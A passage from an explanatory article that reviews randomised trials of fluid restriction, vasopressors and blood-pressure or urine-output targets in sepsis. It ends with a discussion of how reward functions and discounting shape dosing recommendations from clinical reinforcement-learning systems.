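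### CLASSIC and CLOVERS

Three large trials have since tested giving less fluid to adults with sepsis at well-equipped hospitals. CLASSIC is the closest to the woman's situation after she reaches intensive care. It enrolled 1,554 patients with septic shock who had already received at least a litre of fluid, and its main outcome was death within 90 days, according to *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock*. Doctors in the restricted group could give a bolus only for signs of severely poor blood flow, or to replace obvious losses and prevent dehydration. The signs of poor blood flow included a MAP below 50 mm Hg despite vasopressors and, in the first four hours only, urine output below 0.1 ml/kg per hour, which for the woman would be 7 ml an hour. Her MAP of 58 or 59 mm Hg and urine output of 20 to 25 ml an hour would not have justified any of her three boluses,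 and her doctors would have relied on norepinephrine.

CLOVERS enrolled 1,563 patients in the United States earlier in their illness, when their systolic pressure was still low after 1 to 3 litres of fluid. For 24 hours, one group received vasopressors early and little further fluid, and the other received more fluid first. The trial stopped early because a benefit had become very unlikely.

ARISE FLUIDS, which Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) published in June, enrolled patients even earlier in their treatment. Patients could join after one litre of fluid, before most had received the 30 ml/kg that guidelines suggest. The table shows the results of all three trials, with the restricted group first.

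| Trial | Median fluid after randomisation | Deaths by day 90 | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1.8 v 3.8 litres, in intensive care | 42.3% v 42.1% | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | 1.3 v 3.4 litres, in 24 hours | 14.0% v 14.9% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1.1 v 2.2 litres, in 24 hours | 16.4% v 14.4% | 2.0 (−2.5 to 6.6) |

CLOVERS counted only deaths before patients returned home, and the last interval is a simple calculation from the numbers of deaths.

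The CLASSIC investigators also followed patients for a year. About half of each group had died by then, with slightly more deaths in the restriction group (a difference of 1.5 percentage points, 99% confidence interval −4.8 to 7.8). Quality of life and scores on a short test of thinking and memory were nearly the same in both groups. So there is no sign that restriction had a benefit that took more than 90 days to appear.

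Doctors in the restricted groups of these trials could use vasopressors to reach the blood pressure they wanted, so none of the trials compared a bolus with leaving blood pressure low. In ARISE FLUIDS, physiological measurements followed similar courses in both groups. The adult trials therefore compared two ways of raising blood pressure and provide little evidence about how much it needs to be raised.

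### ARISE FLUIDS in more detail

Peake and colleagues randomised 1,000 adults at 51 sites in three countries between 2021 and 2025, and analysed 963. Each patient had a suspected infection, raised lactate, and either a MAP below 65 or a systolic pressure below 90 after at least a litre of fluid. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped giving fluid and started a vasopressor straight away. They could still give 250 ml boluses for reasons such as two hours of oliguria. In the fluids group, patients got up to another litre in the first hour and then 500 ml boluses as needed. Doctors started a vasopressor once they judged that the patient had had enough fluid.

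The two groups' treatment differed less than their names suggest. Over 24 hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 1,108 ml less fluid than the fluids group. In the vasopressor group, 86.5% of patients received a vasopressor, starting after a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 67.6% in the fluids group, starting after a median of 1.4 hours. Including the 1.5 litres that a typical patient had already received, total fluid was roughly 2.6 litres in the vasopressor group and 3.7 litres in the fluids group. The woman's 3.6 litres by midnight would have been typical of the fluids group.

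| Outcome | Vasopressor group | Fluids group | Effect (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 | difference 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.7) |
| Death by day 28 | 12.9% | 10.0% | relative risk 1.29 (0.91 to 1.85) |
| Death by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% | relative risk 1.14 (0.85 to 1.54) |
| Renal replacement therapy | 6.2% | 5.2% | relative risk 1.20 (0.72 to 2.01) |
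| Invasive ventilation | 15.4% | 15.1% | relative risk 1.02 (0.76 to 1.37) |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.6% | 5.0% | relative risk 0.12 (0.03 to 0.39) |

The one clear difference is in pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, with 3 cases in the group given less fluid and 24 in the group given more. Doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving and, as Peake and colleagues acknowledge, may have looked harder for oedema or reported it more readily after giving a lot of fluid. But extra fluid is a well-known cause of pulmonary oedema, and reporting bias seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The group given more fluid did not have more patients put on ventilators. This is some evidence against the idea that intensive care merely hides the harm seen in FEAST, at least for an extra litre.

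### What the confidence intervals leave open

Both groups had a median of 76 days, and the interval excludes a difference of more than three days, so the two approaches are nearly equivalent for a typical survivor. About 15% of patients died and were counted as having zero days, but the median describes the patient in the middle of the group, so a few more or fewer deaths would barely change it.

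The results on mortality are much less precise. They are compatible with anything from restriction preventing 25 deaths per 1,000 patients to restriction causing 66. The harmful bolus in the earlier invented example caused 20 extra deaths per 1,000. ARISE FLUIDS can't rule out harm of that size, or the possibility that fluid saves several times as many lives. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors* reports one investigator's conclusion that clinicians can use either approach. That is reasonable advice for a doctor who has to choose today, but the trial hasn't shown that the choice makes no difference.

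Combining the trials narrows the range. The average of the three differences in the earlier table, weighted by their precision, is 0.2 percentage points more deaths with restriction (95% confidence interval from 2.2 points fewer to 2.6 points more). This is a rough calculation, since the trials differed in their patients and in how they counted deaths. It still suggests that an extra litre or two doesn't do as much harm to adults in well-equipped hospitals as boluses did in FEAST, where the difference was 3.3 points, and that the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid would change survival only slightly on average, if at all.

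The trials are compatible with the cohort studies that link fluid overload to death. An extra 1.1 litres is about 1.4% of a typical ARISE FLUIDS patient's body weight. If all of it stayed in the body and each 1% of body weight raised the odds of death by 4%, as in the adjusted estimate from Hayashi and colleagues, mortality would rise by less than one percentage point, which a trial of this size could not detect. A patient who accumulates 10 litres over a week might be in much greater danger, but these trials hardly tested accumulation on that scale.

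The effect may still differ between patients. Peake and colleagues found no clear difference by age, sex, lactate, severity, source of infection or fluid already given, but each subgroup had only a few hundred patients. They also excluded many of the patients doctors worry about most, including those with heart failure on restricted fluids.

More data should come from EVIS, a British trial that also compares early vasopressors with fluid. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis* shows that the investigators cut the trial's recruitment target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000 and now expect to finish collecting the main outcome around November 2026. At that size, its estimate of the effect on deaths will probably be about as imprecise as that of ARISE FLUIDS.

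### Short-term effects on the kidneys

If venous congestion from fluid injures the kidneys, restricting fluid should reduce AKI even where it doesn't affect deaths. Studies in sepsis offer a hint of this. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found AKI in 22.1% of patients with restriction and 25.7% of those without it. In the randomised trials alone, the relative risk was 0.92 (0.85 to 0.99).

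This effect is small, and removing either CLASSIC or one other study made the overall result statistically non-significant. There was also no clear difference in the more severe stages of AKI, although those intervals were wide. However, extra fluid dilutes creatinine, which can hide mild injury, so restriction may protect the kidneys slightly more than these figures suggest. In ARISE FLUIDS, dialysis was if anything slightly more common with restriction, but the interval runs from a 28% reduction to a doubling.

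The most encouraging result for restricting fluid comes from a pilot trial in patients who already had acute kidney injury (AKI). Vaara, Ostermann and colleagues (2021), in *Restrictive fluid management versus usual care in acute kidney injury (REVERSE-AKI)*, randomised 100 adults at seven intensive care units in Europe and Australia. All had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours, and their doctors judged that they were not short of fluid. In the restricted group, staff avoided maintenance fluid and used diuretics freely, aiming for patients to lose more fluid each day than they took in, but they could still give boluses when they thought it necessary.

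After 72 hours, the patients on restricted fluids had an average net loss of 1,080 ml of fluid, while the others had a net gain of 61 ml. Six of the 46 restricted patients (13%) needed renal replacement therapy, compared with 15 of the 50 others (30%). AKI lasted a median of two days in the restricted group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Halving the use of dialysis would be a remarkable benefit, but there are several reasons to doubt this result. If three more patients in the restricted group had needed dialysis, the rates would have been 20% with restriction and 30% with usual care. The usual-care group was also somewhat sicker at the start, with 66% on ventilators against 49% in the restricted group. Starting dialysis is partly a matter of judgement, and the doctors knew which group each patient was in. Doctors also have one less reason to start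 dialysis when a patient has less excess fluid, so restriction may have reduced the need for dialysis to remove fluid even if the patients' kidneys filtered no better. Avoiding dialysis still has some value to a patient, even if the kidneys are not protected.

Other trials have removed or withheld fluid after the initial emergency. In the ARDS fluid trial, the groups' fluid balances differed by nearly 5 litres by the third day. Vaara and colleagues report that the conservative approach shortened ventilation, with a trend towards less dialysis and no difference in deaths at 60 days. *Protocolized reduction of non-resuscitation fluids versus usual care in septic shock patients*, a feasibility trial, reduced maintenance and other routine fluids rather than boluses. Fluid balance on day three was about 2 litres lower with this approach. AKI and deaths by day 90 did not differ between the groups,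 but the trial was too small to show whether the approach affects either.

### When restriction harmed the kidneys

In RELIEF, by contrast, acute kidney injury (AKI) was more common with restricted fluid. The trial randomised 3,000 adults who were having major abdominal surgery and were at increased risk of complications, for instance because of age, heart disease or diabetes. During the operation and up to 24 hours afterwards, the restricted group received about 3.7 litres of fluid and the liberal group about 6.1 litres. AKI occurred in 8.6% of the restricted group and 5.0% of the liberal group, a difference of 36 cases per 1,000 patients.

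Miller and Pearse (2019), in *Perioperative fluid management*, take this as a sign that surgical practice had become too restrictive, and recommend that patients finish surgery with a positive fluid balance of 1 to 2 litres. Surgical patients may need more fluid because they have often fasted and then lose blood and water during long operations. The woman seemed to be retaining most of her fluid, so RELIEF is a poor guide to her third bolus. But the trial does show that less fluid is not always better for the kidneys. A policy trained to minimise fluid could injure patients whose blood volume really is low.

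The main outcome of RELIEF, which *Fluid assessment, fluid balance, and fluid overload in sick children* describes as survival without disability at one year, hardly differed, at 81.9% with fluid restriction and 82.3% without it. Many cases of AKI were probably mild and temporary. AKI is closer to what patients care about than urine output in the next hour, but it is still partly a surrogate.

### Long-term kidney function

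Hardly any of these trials measured how well survivors' kidneys worked months later. FEAST and the Zambian trial focused on deaths. ARISE FLUIDS recorded dialysis only up to day 28. The one-year follow-up of CLASSIC covered survival, quality of life and cognitive function. REVERSE-AKI counted patients who still depended on dialysis at 90 days and found no significant difference, but with 100 patients it could have detected only a very large one.

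Using dialysis as the outcome also misses most lasting kidney damage. A survivor who has lost a third of her kidney function doesn't need dialysis and may feel well, but she has less in reserve for the next illness. To find such losses, researchers have to measure creatinine again after discharge and compare it with a value from before the illness, which many patients don't have. Muscle loss during a long stay lowers creatinine, so damaged kidneys can look normal.

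A trial large enough to answer the question would be expensive. Suppose 10% of survivors have a lasting loss of kidney function with less fluid and 12% with more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 survivors in each group, several times as many as in any of the adult sepsis trials. If one approach also saved more lives, it might keep alive the patients with the worst kidneys and so look harmful among survivors. MAKE90 avoids this by counting deaths as events, but deaths can then obscure differences in kidney outcomes. In ARISE FLUIDS, about 15% of patients died, so even a substantial difference in lasting kidney damage might barely change the total.

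## Randomised trials of treating to a target

The large fluid trials in adults do not establish how high blood pressure should be or whether low urine output needs correcting. Other trials have randomised patients to different targets, or to different ways of reaching the same target.

### How high to keep blood pressure

Three large trials compared higher and lower MAP targets in patients who needed vasopressors. SEPSISPAM, reported in *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (2014), enrolled adults in France. The 65 trial, run in British intensive care units, enrolled people aged 65 and over whose blood pressure was low because their blood vessels had widened. About half of them had septic shock. OPTPRESS, reported by Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (2025), enrolled Japanese patients aged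 65 and over with septic shock. The table gives the higher target first.

| Trial | Patients | MAP targets (mm Hg) | Deaths by day 90 | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | 776 | 80–85 v 65–70 | 43.8% v 42.3% | 1.5 (−5.4 to 8.5) |
| 65 trial | 2,463 | usual care v 60–65 | 43.8% v 41.0% | 2.9 (−1.1 to 6.8) |
| OPTPRESS | 516 | 80–85 v 65–70 | 39.3% v 28.6% | 10.7 (2.6 to 18.9) |

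The first interval is a simple calculation from the death counts. More patients died with the higher target in all three trials, but only the difference in OPTPRESS is too large to explain easily by chance.

Patients given the lower target usually had pressures above it. In SEPSISPAM, pressures were generally 70 to 75 in the low-target group and 85 to 90 in the high-target group, according to The Bottom Line's *SEPSISPAM*, a summary on a critical care review site, so that trial didn't test a pressure of 65. The 65 trial came closer, with a typical MAP of 66.7 in the lower-target group while on vasopressors, compared with 72.6 under usual care. The lower-target group also received about a third less of the drugs (a median of 17.7 mg against 26.4 mg, in norepinephrine equivalents).

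Older patients seem to tolerate a lower blood pressure target well. In the 65 trial, the confidence interval for mortality rules out more than about 11 extra deaths per 1,000 patients with the lower target. About the same share of each group needed renal replacement therapy (24.8% with the lower target and 24.7% with usual care), and survivors' quality of life and cognition were similar at 90 days and at one year.

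*Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) appraises a meta-analysis of these three trials and a smaller one. Higher targets increased 28-day deaths by about a tenth (relative risk 1.10, 1.01 to 1.19), or one extra death for every 29 patients. They also caused more heart rhythm disturbances. The increase in 90-day deaths was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The meta-analysis rated the certainty of its evidence on deaths as moderate, but Long and Gottlieb think low is more accurate, partly because doctors in some of the trials often departed from the assigned target.

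An earlier analysis of individual records from three trials, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that mortality by day 90 was 2.6 percentage points lower with lower targets, but this difference was also not significant. Together, these results make a substantial survival benefit from a MAP target of 80 unlikely, at least on average, though they don't prove that such a target is dangerous.

### Why more patients died in OPTPRESS

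A 10.7 percentage point increase in mortality is very large for a change in blood pressure target. Morgenstern (2025), in *The continuing quest to treat numbers, not patients (OPTRESS)*, accepts that the higher target didn't help but doubts that it killed one patient in ten. This seems right, because the trial was small and stopped early after an interim analysis suggested harm, so it probably exaggerates the effect. The high-target group was also slightly sicker at the start, with a median SOFA score of 10 versus 9, though adjusting for such differences gave similar results.

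The excess was in deaths that doctors attributed to sepsis itself (30.0% against 17.8%). Deaths from blocked or narrowed vessels, which too much vasopressor might cause, did not differ. Endo and colleagues mention laboratory evidence that norepinephrine weakens the immune response and helps bacteria grow, but they had no measurements to test this in their patients.

*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* suggests that vasopressin, a second vasopressor, may also have contributed to the deaths. The protocol required it once a patient needed a moderate dose of norepinephrine, so the high-target group received far more of it, a median of 34.0 units over three days compared with 11.8. If so, the harm came from the drug rather than the pressure. But raising MAP to 80 in a patient with septic shock usually requires more of some drug, so the distinction may not help the patient much.

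A later analysis of SEPSISPAM, *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), estimated how much of the higher target's effect on deaths ran through the norepinephrine dose a day later. It attributed 2.7 extra deaths per 100 patients (1.2 to 4.7) to this route. The remaining direct effect was 1.7 per 100 and could easily be zero. The trial randomised only the target, and the sickest patients needed the most norepinephrine to reach it, so some of those 2.7 deaths may be due to the illness rather than the drug.

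OPTPRESS also shows why hospital records are misleading on this question. By 36 hours, the median MAP in the low-target group had risen into the high-target group's target range, largely because patients were recovering and no longer needed vasopressors. Meanwhile, some of the sickest patients in the high-target group never reached 80 mmHg despite large doses of vasopressors. Sixteen patients in the high-target group died before reaching their target, compared with five in the low-target group. The recorded pressures alone would therefore link a high MAP to good outcomes, even though patients whose doctors aimed for a high MAP died more often. Endo and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can settle which target is best.

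### Chronic hypertension and dialysis

Long-standing high blood pressure raises the range of pressures over which the kidneys can keep their blood flow steady, so a patient whose MAP is normally 110 mmHg might need more than 65. SEPSISPAM is the best evidence for this. The trial was designed to balance its two groups for chronic hypertension, which makes the result more credible than most subgroup findings.

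Among the 340 patients with chronic hypertension, creatinine doubled in 38.9% with the higher target and 52.0% with the lower one. Renal replacement therapy in the first week was also less common with the higher target, at 31.7% against 42.2%. The trial used set criteria for starting it, so doctors' preferences probably don't explain the whole difference. Mortality did not differ between the two targets.

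*Optimizing mean arterial pressure in septic shock*, a 2015 review, advised a MAP of around 75 to 85 mmHg for patients with chronic hypertension, and The Bottom Line's reviewer also planned to aim higher in these patients.

The later trials did not support a higher target. In the 65 trial, patients with chronic hypertension did not need more renal replacement therapy with the lower target, and fewer of them died (38.2% against 44.3%). This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for survival, although the evidence that hypertension changed the effect was weak. About half the patients in OPTPRESS had known chronic hypertension, and the higher target did not improve any outcome for them. However, in the meta-analysis that Long and Gottlieb appraise, which pools the trials, patients with chronic hypertension received renal replacement therapy less often with higher targets (relative risk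 0.83, 0.71 to 0.98).

So a higher target may spare some of these patients dialysis without helping them survive. Suppose it prevented 105 courses of dialysis per 1,000 patients, as in SEPSISPAM, but caused 34 extra deaths per 1,000, the average across all patients in the meta-analysis. The higher target would then be worthwhile only if a death were less than about three times as bad as a course of dialysis, and few people would accept that. Both figures are uncertain and they come from different groups of patients, but the calculation shows why kidney outcomes can't be judged separately from deaths.

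In OPTPRESS, patients with the higher blood pressure target averaged 18 of the first 28 days free of renal replacement therapy, against 20 for those with the lower target. But the analysis gave zero days to everyone who died within the 28 days, which was 30.4% of the high-target group and 21.6% of the low-target group. Dividing each average by the share who survived gives about 26 days per survivor in both groups. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from the deaths, and isn't evidence that the higher pressure either harmed or protected the kidneys. By hospital discharge, 37.8% of the high-target group and 31.5% of the low-target group had died, were still on dialysis or had lasting loss of kidney function, a difference that could be due to chance.

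### Fluid for low urine output

*Non-interventional follow-up versus fluid bolus in RESPONSE to oliguria* is the most direct test of the woman's second bolus. The investigators randomised 130 adults with at least two hours of oliguria in two Finnish intensive care units. Half received 500 ml of fluid over 30 minutes. Staff observed the others for two hours without giving a bolus or a diuretic. All had already received their initial fluid and had a MAP above 65, with or without vasopressors. The woman's MAP of 59 would have excluded her at three in the afternoon, but she would have qualified if norepinephrine had first raised it above 65.

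| Outcome | Fluid bolus | Watchful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Urine output at least doubled over two hours | 32.8% | 15.9% |
| Median change in urine over two hours | +19 ml | −7 ml |
| Median duration of oliguria | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Median fluid balance after six hours | +1,071 ml | +678 ml |

The bolus did increase urine output. The main outcome, a doubling of output, occurred in a third of patients given a bolus and in about half as many patients without one. Doctors who use doubling as a target would count the bolus as a success in that third, but roughly half of those successes would probably have happened anyway.

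A 500 ml bolus typically increased urine output by only 23 ml over two hours, and after six hours the patients given one still had an extra 387 ml of fluid in their bodies. Their MAP was higher for the first half hour, but not after the first hour. The highest stage of AKI did not differ between the groups. The trial was far too small to show whether a bolus affects recovery or survival, so it can't exclude a modest benefit or harm to the kidneys.

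A follow-up of the same patients, *Fluid bolus increases plasma hyaluronan concentration compared to follow-up strategy*, measured blood levels of hyaluronan, which forms part of the glycocalyx, the inner lining of blood vessels. Levels rose more after a bolus. The bolus may have stripped off some of the lining, which would make later boluses leak out of the vessels faster. But the hyaluronan level is another surrogate, and nobody has shown that a rise of this size matters to patients.

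Most trials of longer treatment involve patients having operations. In goal-directed therapy, doctors give fluid and drugs by a protocol that aims at set measurements, and some protocols include a minimum urine output. A meta-analysis by Egal and colleagues (2016) found that adding the reversal of oliguria (low urine output) to the goals did not reduce kidney dysfunction. *Targeting urine output and 30-day mortality in goal-directed therapy* (van der Zee, Egal and colleagues, 2017) examined whether low urine output is a cause of death that doctors can change or only a sign of illness, and found too little evidence that targeting it affects mortality.

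An important weakness of these meta-analyses is that most of the trials randomised patients to different protocols rather than to having or not having a urine target, so much of the comparison is between trials. Trials with a urine target may differ from the others in other ways, such as how much fluid patients received or what kind of surgery they had. The meta-analyses give reason to doubt that the target helps, but they don't show that ignoring low urine output is safe for everyone.

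Raising blood pressure doesn't reliably increase urine output either. *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic Ischemia and Mortality*, a systematic review, describes two early studies in which doctors raised MAP from 65 to 85 in patients with septic shock. The patients' hearts pumped more blood, but urine flow and creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney filtration, did not improve.

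### Better numbers and more deaths

Two treatments for low blood pressure improved the readings on the monitor but turned out to be harmful. Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid whose large molecules should keep it in the bloodstream longer, so that a smaller volume can support blood pressure. Doctors used it widely until two large trials appeared in 2012. 6S compared it with a balanced salt solution in patients with severe sepsis in Scandinavia, and CHEST compared it with saline in a broader group of intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand. The other treatment, 546C88, is the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor that Kavanagh and Meyer use as their example. Its main trial, published in 2004, compared it with a placebo.

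| Trial | Patients | Deaths, treatment v comparison | Renal replacement therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6S (starch) | about 800 | 51% v 43% by day 90 | 22% v 16% |
| CHEST (starch) | about 7,000 | 18.0% v 17.0% by day 90 | 7.0% v 5.8% |
| 546C88 | 797 | 59% v 49% by day 28 | not the focus |

The difference in deaths in CHEST could be due to chance, but in both starch trials, more patients given starch received renal replacement therapy. SCCM now recommends against starches in sepsis and rates the evidence as high-certainty, which it does for very few of its recommendations.

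In CHEST, the usual measurements also hid the problem. Fewer patients developed new circulatory failure on starch than on saline (36.5% against 39.9%). Milder kidney injury, as defined by the standard criteria of the time, was also less common on starch (34.6% against 38.0%). This is probably partly because those criteria count urine output as well as creatinine, and starch can temporarily raise urine output. A doctor or a program that relied on blood pressure, urine output and early kidney injury would have chosen starch.

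In an earlier trial of 546C88 with 312 patients, shock resolved within three days in 40% of those on the drug and 24% of those on placebo, with no clear difference in deaths. These results looked promising enough to justify the larger trial, which its monitors stopped early because of the deaths.

The mechanism is easier to follow than with starch, because 546C88 raised vascular resistance while lowering cardiac output. If resistance rises by 40% and cardiac output falls by 20%, MAP rises by about 12% (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, ignoring venous pressure), but the organs receive a fifth less blood. More of the deaths in the treated group were from failure of the heart and circulation, which fits this explanation. Dosing may also have contributed, since doctors increased the dose until they reached the target pressure and so gave the most to patients whose vessels responded least.

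Norepinephrine also raises vascular resistance, but doctors have used it for decades without a comparable sign of harm at ordinary doses, so these results don't mean that every drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous. Doctors couldn't have told from MAP alone which of the two drugs was safe.

### Capillary refill time

A better target might be a more direct measure of blood flow in the tissues. One such measure is capillary refill time, which is how long a fingertip takes to regain its colour after a doctor presses it until it turns pale. More than three seconds is abnormal. The test costs nothing and its result can change within minutes, so it can serve as a target during the first hours of treatment.

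ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, published in 2019, randomised 424 patients with septic shock to treatment aimed at normalising capillary refill time or lowering lactate. By day 28, 34.9% of the refill group and 43.4% of the lactate group had died, a difference just short of statistical significance. ReachMD's *CRT-Guided Resuscitation Improves Hierarchical Outcomes in Early Septic Shock* (2026) describes its successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, which compared a refill-time protocol with usual care in 1,467 patients in 19 countries.

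The protocol combined the refill test with other measurements and treatments. If refill was slow, doctors checked pulse pressure (the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in each heartbeat) and diastolic pressure (the lowest). They gave a bolus only to patients whose hearts were likely to respond to fluid, and norepinephrine to those with low diastolic pressure. If refill stayed slow, the next steps were an ultrasound of the heart, a trial of higher MAP in patients with chronic hypertension, and a small dose of dobutamine, which makes the heart pump harder. Over six hours, patients on the protocol received less fluid than the others (595 ml against 847 ml) and more often received dobutamine (12.3% against 5.3%).

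The main result was a win ratio of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). Analysts calculate it by comparing patients on the protocol with patients under usual care, one pair at a time. They first compare death within 28 days. If that doesn't decide the pair, the patient who needed vital support for less time wins, and if that is also tied, the one who left hospital sooner wins. Patients on the protocol won 48.9% of the pairs and lost 42.1%, with the rest tied, so the win ratio is 48.9 ÷ 42.1 = 1.16.

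Nearly all of this advantage came from shorter support rather than better survival. Mortality was 26.5% in the protocol group and 26.6% under usual care, so the pairs decided by death split almost evenly, with roughly a fifth of all pairs favouring each group. Patients on the protocol had an average of 16.5 days free of vital support, compared with 15.4 under usual care.

An extra day without a ventilator, vasopressor or dialysis has some value to a patient. But doctors knew which patients were on the protocol and decided when to stop support, so part of that day may reflect how they managed the drugs rather than faster recovery. The trial also tested the protocol as a whole, so the benefit may have come from checking whether the heart would respond to fluid before giving it, which doctors could do without measuring refill time.

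FEAST also gives reason for caution, because fluid boluses cleared signs of poor blood flow in more children but increased deaths. A sign that seems to reflect blood flow to the tissues more directly can still fail as a target if doctors pursue it with a harmful treatment. The ANDROMEDA protocols limited this risk by restricting who got fluid. SCCM suggests using capillary refill time only alongside other measures, based on low-certainty evidence.

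### Trials that aimed at the kidneys

Some trials have made kidney injury or recovery the main outcome. BigpAK-2, a European trial published in 2025, enrolled patients who had just had major surgery and had raised urine levels of two proteins that signal kidney stress. For half of them, staff tried to protect the kidneys by monitoring the circulation more closely and adjusting fluid and drugs to match, avoiding medicines that are toxic to the kidneys, and controlling blood sugar.

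About 14% of the patients who received the package had moderate or severe AKI within 72 hours, compared with about 22% of the others. But the groups did not clearly differ in major adverse kidney events by day 90 (MAKE90).

The package may have prevented injuries that would have healed anyway, or mainly kept urine output above the diagnostic threshold. Alternatively, the trial, with about 1,200 patients, may have been too small to detect a long-term benefit. If the package prevents 80 cases of AKI per 1,000 patients, and one in ten of those cases would have led to death or lasting damage, it would prevent 8 such events per 1,000. If 10% of patients have such an event without the package, a trial would need more than 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The result is therefore compatible with a long-term benefit, but the early reduction in AKI doesn't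 establish one.

LIBERATE-D, an American trial also from 2025, randomised 220 patients on dialysis for AKI to two groups. The first had dialysis three times a week, a common schedule. The second had it only for a specific reason, based on blood tests or symptoms. By the time they left hospital, 64% of the second group had recovered enough kidney function to stop dialysis, compared with 50% of the first.

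The raw difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 27, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Fewer dialysis sessions could plausibly help because dialysis can lower blood pressure suddenly, and each fall may injure a recovering kidney again. Doctors may also notice recovery sooner when they have to justify each session. Regular dialysis keeps blood tests closer to normal, but there is no sign here that this helped the kidneys recover.

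### Which targets have earned trust

MAP has the strongest case as a treatment target, but only as a minimum and over a narrow range. SCCM grades the evidence for an initial target of 65 mm Hg over higher ones as moderate in certainty, and considers anything within about 5 mm Hg of the target reasonable in practice. The 65 trial supports the guideline's lower range of 60 to 65 mm Hg for older patients, though SCCM grades that evidence as low in certainty. Nobody has shown that raising MAP from these levels to 85 mm Hg saves lives, and it may increase deaths among older patients. The best target is least certain for patients with chronic hypertension, because a higher one might spare some of them dialysis.

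None of the trials deliberately left patients with a MAP below 60 mmHg, so they can't guide treatment below that level. The case for treating a MAP of 50 mmHg rests on physiology and on the poor outcomes seen in patients with pressures that low. That evidence is probably good enough, but it doesn't show where between 50 and 60 mmHg the danger starts.

The evidence does not support giving fluid to correct low urine output, at least in stable patients who have already had their initial fluid and have an adequate MAP, but low output is still useful as a warning. Capillary refill time is a promising target for the first six hours of septic shock when doctors use it with tests of whether fluid will help. SCCM suggests following lactate but advises against using a normal level as the endpoint for giving fluid. A lower rate of AKI at 72 hours is worthwhile, but BigpAK-2 did not establish whether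 it leads to better kidney outcomes at 90 days.

The evidence supports relying on MAP when it is raised with norepinephrine at ordinary doses after a first round of fluid, but not when it is raised with starch, 546C88 or a fifth litre of saline. For the woman in the example, the trials support raising her MAP from 58 to about 65. They give her doctor little reason to aim for 80, or to order another bolus if her MAP is back at 65 and she is still passing 25 ml of urine an hour.

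## How a reward function can represent short-term and long-term outcomes

Gottesman and colleagues warned that a learning system rewarded only for blood pressure could do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. They suggest weighing several rewards, with advice from clinicians, so that the reward function can reflect early goals such as coming off a ventilator or late ones such as avoiding permanent organ damage. The designer then has to decide how much each outcome is worth and how much a late outcome counts relative to an early one.

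### How much a late outcome counts

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the AI Clinician, which chose fluid and vasopressor doses, worked in four-hour steps. With steps of that length and γ = 0.99, a reward 72 hours away is 18 steps away and keeps 0.99¹⁸, or 83%, of its value. A reward 90 days away is 540 steps away and keeps 0.99⁵⁴⁰, or 0.4%. A reward of 100 points for survival at 90 days would therefore be worth less than half a point today, and one point for good blood pressure later the same day would outweigh it.

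The same discount factor γ shrinks a future reward more over a given period when the steps are shorter. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to design rewards for intensive care, uses one-hour steps. With a γ of 0.99 per hour, a reward 72 hours away would keep 48% of its value.

Studies that reward 90-day survival usually avoid discounting it over the full 90 days by attaching the outcome to the last recorded step. Their records typically cover a few days of treatment, and after that the developer may know only whether and when the patient died. If the record ends at 72 hours, the 522 steps left before day 90 contain no measurements or doses to learn from, so including them would only shrink the reward. Survival keeps 83% of its value after discounting when it is attached to the end of the 72-hour record.

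This fix is sensible but has drawbacks. A death on day five counts the same as a death on day 85. The discount depends on when the record ends rather than when the patient dies, so an outcome attached to a 24-hour record keeps 94% of its value. The system also learns the value of three days of its own treatment followed by whatever the doctors did next.

Xu and colleagues prefer to count only deaths before discharge from intensive care, because later ones are outside the system's control. They argue that a system penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. Late deaths unrelated to the treatment do add noise, but they shouldn't favour one dose over another on average. Ignoring late deaths also ignores any that the treatment caused, and a patient who died on a ward the day after leaving the unit would count as a success.

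### One decision under different rewards

Suppose a patient's MAP is below target. She has an 80% chance of reaching the target with a fluid bolus and a 50% chance without one. Her risk of dying within 90 days is 21% with the bolus and 20% without it, and her risk of surviving but depending on dialysis is 6% with it and 4% without. These figures are invented, but the adult trials can't rule out effects of this size in either direction.

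Suppose survival earns 15 points, death costs 15 and reaching the target earns b points. The table ignores discounting.

| Part of the reward | Bolus | No bolus |
|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | 0.79 × 15 − 0.21 × 15 = 8.7 | 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 × 15 = 9.0 |
| Reaching the target | 0.8b | 0.5b |
| Dialysis dependence, if it costs 15 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

If the designer leaves dialysis out of the reward, the bolus scores higher when 0.3b is more than 0.3, so when b is more than 1. With the dialysis penalty, 0.3b must be more than 0.6, so b must be more than 2. At b = 1.5, the system would therefore recommend the bolus without the penalty and withhold it with the penalty, for the same patient and under the same assumptions about fluid.

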